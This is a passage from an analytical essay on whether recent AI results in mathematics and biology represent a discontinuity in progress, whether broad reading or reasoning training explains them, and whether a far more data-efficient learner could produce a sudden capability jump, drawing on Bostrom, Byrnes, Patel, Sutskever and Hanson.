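This gain is only in mathematics, and whether it is a jump depends on the trend it's compared with. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August, and the best-known of those solutions dates from May. If AI solved four in the three and a half months to the end of August, 17 more at the same rate would have taken about 15 months. They took about two, so they came only a little over a year ahead of the trend, which is itself very short. But if mathematicians without AI would have solved one such problem a year, the 17 solutions came nearly 17 years early, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The rate of one a year is an assumption, and at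 three a year the lead would be less than six years.

### Hypotheses in the laboratory

The best-known AI discoveries in biology are at an earlier stage. Most are hypotheses that have passed a first experiment. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a set of programs, based on the company's Gemini models, that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank them. Google's researchers and their partners tested it on three subjects. For acute myeloid leukaemia, it suggested existing drugs, some of which slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. For liver scarring, it suggested biological targets. Drugs aimed at some of these reduced signs of scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, but neither this test nor the leukaemia one involved patients.

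The third subject was how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The co-scientist suggested that these pieces attach themselves to tails from many different viruses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found this in experiments but had not published it, so their result could be used to check the suggestion. Penadés told New Scientist that all the parts had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. This is close to what Swanson did with fish oil. However, people had chosen the question, and the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team about how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, which contained most of the answer.

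Robin, a system that the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described in May 2025, carried out more of the research process. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, then suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and chose what to try next. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma. In a dish, the drug made the cells clear more waste. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease before. A clinical trial would be needed to find out whether it helps patients see.

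Reading contributed to Robin's result, but so did the experiments, since Robin used the first round's results to choose the drugs for the second.

FutureHouse and a related company, Edison Scientific, followed Robin with Kosmos in late 2025. A user gives Kosmos a goal and a dataset, and for up to twelve hours it alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature. A typical run reads about 1,500 papers. Its developers reported seven discoveries, in subjects from brain science to materials. Three matched results that researchers had already reached but Kosmos had not read during the run, and the developers presented the other four as new.

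Independent scientists also checked individual statements in Kosmos's reports. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, they judged 85% of the statements about data analysis to be accurate, 82% of those about the literature and 57.9% of those that interpreted the combined results. If a conclusion needed one statement of each kind and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 40% of the time. Kosmos scored lowest on putting findings together, which in the reading argument is the step that is supposed to take a machine beyond the specialists.

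Searching through many experiments can produce useful results in biology with much less reading. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo, where the model proposed experiments, received the results and proposed more. This reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A person could have chosen some of the same experiments but couldn't easily have kept up with a robot that tests thousands of mixtures.

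People can also disagree about the source of a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may have connected those findings with something the group had missed in the literature, which would be a gain from reading. It may instead have mostly repeated what the group had told it, in which case the discovery was the group's. The two statements don't show which happened, and an experiment confirming that the enzymes work wouldn't either.

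The enzyme and Navier–Stokes disputes both raise the possibility that a model learned about unpublished work from its users. Scientists now describe such work to chatbots, and companies may train later models on some of these conversations. An outsider who finds nothing similar in the journals may then credit the model with a discovery that someone had typed into a chatbot.

### Which fields came first

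Within mathematics, the gains came in many fields at once. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) lists Astra's results in geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, cryptography and combinatorics. The October manuscripts add algebra, number theory and mathematical logic. A model that had learned only one trick would not produce results in so many areas.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares how models perform in other sciences. Specialists in four fields chose about ten research tasks for each field from projects they cared about, such as planning how to make a molecule, and turned them into 1,125 questions. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly. GPT-5 appears twice because the researchers varied how much it reasoned before answering.

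| Field | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Chemistry | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Materials | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Physics | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Scores are fairly close across the four fields but vary widely between individual tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum, though a chemist may need both skills in the same week. These models are from 2025, and stronger ones would probably score higher, but the results show how uneven ability can be in systems trained on text about every field.

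Models from different companies also tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, and they often gave the same wrong answer to the hardest questions. Song and colleagues think similar training text is a plausible cause. If so, reading the same record may lead machines to make the same mistakes, and checking one machine's answer against others' would help less than it seems. Problems 74 and 126 are a partial exception, because one model found several different arguments for each.

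In another part of the study, models worked on whole projects, in which they proposed hypotheses, ran simulations or experiments, and revised their ideas. They sometimes did well even when they had scored badly on the separate tasks involved, since a model that can see the results and try again doesn't need to be right the first time.

This fits the most common explanation for why mathematics came first, which is that its answers are easy to check. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof, and a program can discard thousands of wrong ones. cpwalker argues that progress will be slowest where people have to judge what a surprising result means, because developers have no easy test for which judgments to reward. The Kosmos scores follow this pattern. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, most physicists looked for a hidden planet. Einstein proposed that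 mass curves space and time, but no automatic check available at the start would have favoured his explanation.

Easy checking is only part of mathematics' advantage. A chemist can check a proposed structure by comparing its predicted spectrum with the measured one, yet GPT-5 did badly at proposing structures. In mathematics, nobody has to wait for an experiment, and nearly everything a proof needs is in print. AI companies have also spent a lot of money on it.

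How easily a result can be checked affects which discoveries people know about, as well as what machines can do. If a model suggested a correct proof and a correct cure on the same day, a computer could confirm the proof that evening, while the cure might spend ten years in trials. Some of the gap between mathematics and medicine may therefore exist because medical results take longer to confirm. That can't explain the whole gap, because the models' interpretations of data are worse even when experts can judge them immediately.

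How scientists use AI may widen the differences between fields. cpwalker cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which researchers who adopted AI methods published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. AI drew them towards subjects with plenty of data. Researchers who adopt AI are probably more productive to begin with, so the threefold difference may exaggerate its effect. But the narrowing goes against the hope that a machine with everyone's knowledge would lead people to neglected connections between subjects.

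### Whether reading explains the discoveries

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the jump has already happened. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion), he points out that computers had superhuman memory and speed long before they could handle language. Language models added roughly human-level language and pattern recognition. A machine with all of these abilities can do things no person can, such as read a scientific literature in minutes, extract many of its main conclusions and be an expert in every subject at once. In his view, machines need no further improvement to count as superintelligent.

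This is close to Bostrom's story, in which the machine has speed and memory and lacks only comprehension. Smith also has some evidence that breadth itself is useful. One of his readers, a theoretical physicist, asks a model whether an idea from his field exists in others, and it lists the names those fields use for it, which are hard to search for without already knowing them. Another reader mentions Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof depended on somebody noticing a connection with a distant part of mathematics.

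Smith may overstate how much a machine reads at a time. Even Kosmos covers about 1,500 papers in a run that can last half a day, which is far more than a person could manage but much less than the literature of a large field. Smith wrote before the largest mathematical announcements, and said it wasn't yet clear whether AI was speeding up science, partly because much of what people published with it was poor. He thinks machines may never be much better than people at judgment and intuition. If so, subjects that depend on judgment would gain much less than mathematics.

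The main difficulty with Smith's explanation is timing. Models had read an enormous amount by 2023, when Dwarkesh Patel asked why they had discovered nothing, but the important mathematical results came in 2026. If wide reading had been enough, those results should have come years earlier.

Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. All five models in Epoch's test came out after 2024 and could use the same library, but only Astra solved anything. Song and colleagues found that training a model to reason improved its scores on most tasks, while GPT-5 without reasoning did barely better than GPT-4o, which was released more than a year earlier. They suggest that the gains from pretraining had levelled off for this kind of question. OpenAI attributes its Navier–Stokes effort partly to a "step change" in a model that had been in training for only a few days, and the supply of human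 writing is unlikely to have changed much in that time.

The reading may still have been important, since a model that had read no mathematics would not know what a graph or a prime number was. Bostrom allowed for a machine that had taken in text without being able to digest it, and training in reasoning may have let models use what they had read years before. The delay would then be the time developers took to find the right training, and the gain would have required both the reading and the training.

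### What a fair test would hold fixed

Epoch's test holds the problems, budget, tools and human help fixed, but the models differ in size, in what they read and in how they were trained. Measuring the effect of wide reading would take at least four models of the same size. Two would train on the whole record and two on mathematics and ordinary prose, all four on the same number of tokens. One model from each pair would then get the same training in reasoning. All four would try the same open problems with the same budget, and the researchers would report every attempt.

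The invented scores below show why two models wouldn't be enough.

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | 1 | 10 |
| Wide reading | 2 | 30 |

In this example, wide reading adds one point for the models that can't reason well and 20 for those that can. Someone who tested only the models that can't reason well would conclude that reading hardly matters, and someone who tested only models that had all read equally widely would attribute the whole difference in scores to reasoning. If the models with narrow reading had instead scored 1 and 30, wide reading would have added nothing for the models that can reason well, and Smith's explanation would be wrong for those problems.

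The problems would have to be new to the models. One way to ensure this is to use unpublished results. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research whose solutions were unpublished. Thirty referees judged the answers of four AI systems without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing answer. The referees also judged whether the work was original and cited the right sources, which Lean can't do.

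For the laboratory sciences, the researchers would also have to pay for experiments. They could collect twenty hypotheses on the same disease from each of the four models and twenty from a group of specialists, and a laboratory that didn't know their origin would test all 100. They should report the failures too. The models should have no access to anyone's unpublished findings, because otherwise a success could have the same explanation that the Copenhagen group gave for the enzymes.

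## Whether a more efficient learner could still produce the jump

Grace and Tomasik were largely right that machines would get through the available text while they were still learning to read. But what a machine gains from a text also depends on how it learns. A present-day model may be unable to use a result that appeared in only one of the articles it read. If somebody invented a method that took in each article fully at one reading, the public record would again contain a great deal for machines to learn. Developers already store the text, so they could run the new method over it as soon as it worked.

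Bostrom's argument covers a more efficient learner, because it allows for a machine that has been unable to digest the material. Such a learner could also follow the order of events he describes, learning to read before it absorbs the written record. Present models gain reading ability and knowledge together, but a twelve-year-old can follow a book after encountering fewer than 100 million words. A machine that learned to read from so few words would still have nearly the whole written record left to read.

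### Comparing models with people

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. At that rate, a twenty-year-old has encountered 40 to 140 million words, or about 10⁸. Large models now train on more than 10¹³ tokens, about 100,000 times as much. Warstadt and colleagues give a ratio of only 1,000 to 10,000 because they compare children with older models.

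A better method might not get 100,000 times as much out of the same library. The Library of Congress's books contain about as many words as 20,000 people combined encounter in their first twenty years. Nobody has learned everything in them, and even a perfect learner would have to read a page to learn what is on it. Much of a model's training text therefore supplies knowledge that no single person has.

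People also learn from more than words. A child who hears the word "dog" can usually see the dog and touch it. Warstadt and colleagues mention sensory input, interaction with others and inborn biases about language as possible reasons children need so little text.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025) that he thinks evolution helped people a lot with seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for millions of years. It probably helped much less with mathematics and programming, which are too recent. People still learn these reliably, so he suspects they simply have a better way of learning. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the human method harder to copy.

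The BabyLM challenge tests what current methods can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. In the first round, in 2023, entrants trained models on at most 100 million words, which they could reuse without limit. On the challenge's tests, the best models beat Llama 2, which was trained on about two trillion tokens. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge as aimed at specific tests of syntax. A model may learn grammar from little text but need far more to learn a subject like chemistry.

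Many entrants trained their models in stages, for example by starting with simpler text. This mostly didn't help, though some saw small improvements. Bostrom's machine needs the easier books to prepare it for the harder ones, so it would probably have to learn differently from these models.

### What better methods have gained so far

Developers have a growing reason to get more out of each page. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found training on the same text up to four times nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition fell off quickly.

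Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. Under ordinary training, a model that was too large or made too many passes over the text began to fit accidents of wording in it and became worse at predicting other texts. A penalty on large weights, up to about 30 times as strong as usual, fixed this. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further.

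Researchers express such gains by working out how much text the ordinary method would need to do equally well. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives this formula for the ordinary method's prediction error with unlimited computing, where D is the number of training tokens in billions:

1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

For 200 million tokens, the formula gives an error of about 3.77. Kim and colleagues estimate that the stronger penalty could lower it to 3.43. The ordinary method would need about 480 million tokens to match that, so the gain is about 2.4 times. Averaging many models raises the gain to about 3.1 times, adjusting their training to suit averaging raises it to about 3.9, and the full combination raises it to 5.17. These figures assume infinitely large models or infinitely many of them, but an average of only three models beat the best the penalty alone could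 achieve.

The gain was larger when the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than the ordinary method on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in ordinary pretraining, using 100 million tokens and an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total.

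These improvements are real, but they are closer to a factor of 10 than a factor of 100,000. They came from several separate changes that each helped a little.

### Learners that start out ignorant

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, expects a much larger change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain proves a better method exists. The plan for a brain fits in the human genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same basic brain invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He guesses that a machine with this core could learn to think like a person, at a person's speed, on about one gaming graphics processor.

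Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner would pass human ability soon after anyone noticed it. Language models improved quickly by imitating what people wrote, but further progress gets harder once a model has absorbed what people know. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond that took little more. He estimates that getting from the point where the new method seems relevant to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of waiting.

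The resulting machine might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example. According to Byrnes, it would then spend a day reading and experimenting with the code, and end up understanding the subject more deeply than any human expert. This scenario is very close to Bostrom's machine in the library and doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, so progress would be fast even if nobody put in more effort.

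Sutskever told Patel that he imagines a machine like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", which knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor and would do much of its learning at work. He compares current models to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests. Another student does well after 100 hours, and Sutskever and Patel both expect that student to have the better career.

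Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, thinks models need to learn from experience as they go. He says improving a model now is like teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then writing instructions for the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories without overwriting old ones. Language models have something like the brain's slower learning system but no hippocampus.

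Patel expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn on the job, because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learn, and one AI could in effect learn every job in the economy. A commenter on his later essay pointed out that even inefficient learners might benefit from pooling. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a job and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. If 10,000 copies pooled their experience perfectly, they would accumulate the necessary million hours in 100 hours. This wouldn't work for a task like winning a war, which nobody can try thousands of times in parallel.

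Unlike Bostrom's, Patel's discontinuity would come from learning on the job instead of from existing text. Such learning could supply much of the know-how that people never wrote down. But a machine that could learn from a single experience might also learn from a single article, in which case the written record would add to the gain.

### Whether the method would work badly at first

Patel himself doesn't expect continual learning to arrive all at once. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares it to learning from examples in a prompt, an ability that GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He expects a weak form first and thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years.

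Training in reasoning is a useful precedent because it helped models make better use of the text they had already been trained on. Patel notes that getting from GPT-4 to o1 took two years, although the method looks simple in retrospect. Capability then grew faster, but the overall index showed no ten-year discontinuity.

New methods can still come quickly. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024 among the landmark discoveries behind current models. He argues that advanced AI may be near even if it needs another such discovery. His argument leaves open how abruptly a better learner would improve.

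Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He replies that people who expect gradual progress need to identify something that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. More speed, more copies and larger models would all be easy to add, and he can't see what else would hold it back.

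A lack of reliable feedback might slow even a more efficient learner in some fields. AlphaZero got a result as soon as each game ended, but a machine studying medicine would have to wait for experiments. A machine might therefore become superhuman in mathematics while still improving slowly in medicine.

Good learning may instead consist of many separate skills. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks a project would need to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning to be much better at learning in general. The series of small gains that Kim and colleagues found fits this view. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that the many improvements to language models depend largely on their need for huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like machine wouldn't share.

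Developers might also combine an unfinished version of the new method with existing models. If the new component learned quickly but used language badly, a language model could write its output. The combination would be useful before the new method could work alone, so progress would be more gradual.

### Whether computing would delay it

The measured savings in text require a lot of computing. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens of text for each weight, while Q Labs used 180 weights for each token. At that ratio, a model trained on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would need 2.7 quadrillion weights, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest Llama 3 model has. The computing needed for each pass over the text would increase by the same factor. If computing for pretraining kept growing fourfold a year, developers would have to wait about six years for that much.

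But developers could start with scientific papers instead of the whole web. Ten million papers would contain about 100 billion tokens. Training a model with 180 weights per token on all of them once would take about a third of the computing used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Ten passes would take about three times as much computing as that model did, which a large developer could afford. Nobody has shown that Q Labs' tenfold gain would hold at this size. If it did, a shortage of computing wouldn't prevent a sudden jump in capability from the scientific literature.

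Byrnes expects the new method to need so little computing that there would be almost no delay. He bases this estimate on his views about what the brain computes, but doesn't defend it in the essay. Sutskever claims only that showing that an idea works takes little computing. He told Patel that AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors from 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only as people confirmed its value with more and more computing, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can therefore reveal a new method years before anyone gets its full benefit.

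### How much is left to gain

A new method would have to improve on models that have already learned a lot from the same text. The formula for the ordinary method gives a rough idea of how this affects the gain, and the table shows how much prediction error would fall if a learner needed less text to do equally well.

| Text available | Fall in error if 5.17 times as efficient | Fall in error if 100,000 times as efficient |
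|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens | 0.59 | 1.75 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.04 | 0.13 |

With 15 trillion tokens, even a 100,000-fold improvement would raise the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token by only about 14%. These figures extend the formula far beyond the experiments behind it and assume that a new learner would have the same minimum error of 1.89. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes a limit to how much a model can gain from further training on a fixed collection of text, but an estimate based on present models may not apply to a different kind of learner.

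More importantly, a model could gain much of the knowledge that the reading argument depends on with little change in its average error. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a finding reported in only one article. If a new method raised the model's probability for these tokens from 1% to 99%, its average error would fall by less than 0.005, even though it would have learned a huge number of obscure findings. If it could also combine them, it might make many discoveries like Swanson's.

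A discontinuity is harder to achieve because language models have recently improved so fast. At the recent rate on Epoch AI's index, a ten-year discontinuity would mean beating the trend by about 150 points, more than three times the whole rise since GPT-4. A new learner could be a major advance on every existing model and still fall well short of that.

### Rivals with the same library

Hanson's main objection to a sudden local takeoff is that everyone else is innovating too. He asks what could let one small project improve its software so much faster than the rest of the world. A project that sells its improvements earns money for further work but lets others build on them. If it keeps them secret, it gives up that income and still has to compete with everything the rest of the world invents.

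Companies have copied recent advances in AI quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitor and described its training method four months later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects companies to copy continual learning quickly too, because people could work out a lot about the method by using it. He also thinks a company would gain less from each additional copy of its AI that it put to work. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed.

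Copying doesn't necessarily prevent a jump. If one company's model came twelve years ahead of the trend and every rival caught up six months later, AI Impacts would still record a twelve-year discontinuity. To make progress gradual, rivals would have to copy and improve the method while it was still weak.

Byrnes doubts that competitors would get the chance to respond. With so little computing to pay for, a project wouldn't need early customers, and its researchers would have more reason to improve the method than to sell an unfinished version. The change might also happen too quickly for a competitor to react. Hanson's objection would be weaker only if Byrnes is right about both the cost and the speed.

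### Early signs

If learning improves gradually, the amount of text a learner needs should keep falling as researchers combine more improvements, and companies should release weak forms of continual learning before strong ones. A sudden thousandfold drop in the text needed would be much better evidence for Byrnes's view, especially if the learner also reasoned well and kept its advantage as the collection of text grew.

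A more direct test of whether a machine learns more from each page would be to have it read invented documents, like those about Kestrin's compound, only once and then question it. Researchers could then repeat the test with thousands of articles to check whether new facts overwrite old ones.

An efficient learner would also make Swanson's case a fairer test. If a machine could learn to understand medicine from text published before 1986, researchers could find out whether it noticed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

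In December 2025, Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying for special practice environments to teach their models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He took this as a sign that the companies didn't expect models to learn such skills on the job soon. If companies stopped buying these environments and their models still mastered unfamiliar software, that would suggest the models had a better way of learning.

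Continued progress by language models doesn't show which case is true. The Decoder reports that Sutskever expects scaling to keep bringing improvements while "something important" remains missing. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes compares language models to chess engines, which keep getting stronger without becoming able to do everything else. But he had also predicted that language models would remain research tools and never become independent researchers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts against this, though OpenAI staff gave the agents a lot of help.

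A method like the one Byrnes describes might give little public warning. He expects it to look useless beside language models until shortly before it overtakes them, so the early evidence would be in small experiments that few people notice. Some of that evidence may never be published. When Patel asked how a machine could learn as people do, Sutskever said he had ideas but couldn't discuss them freely.
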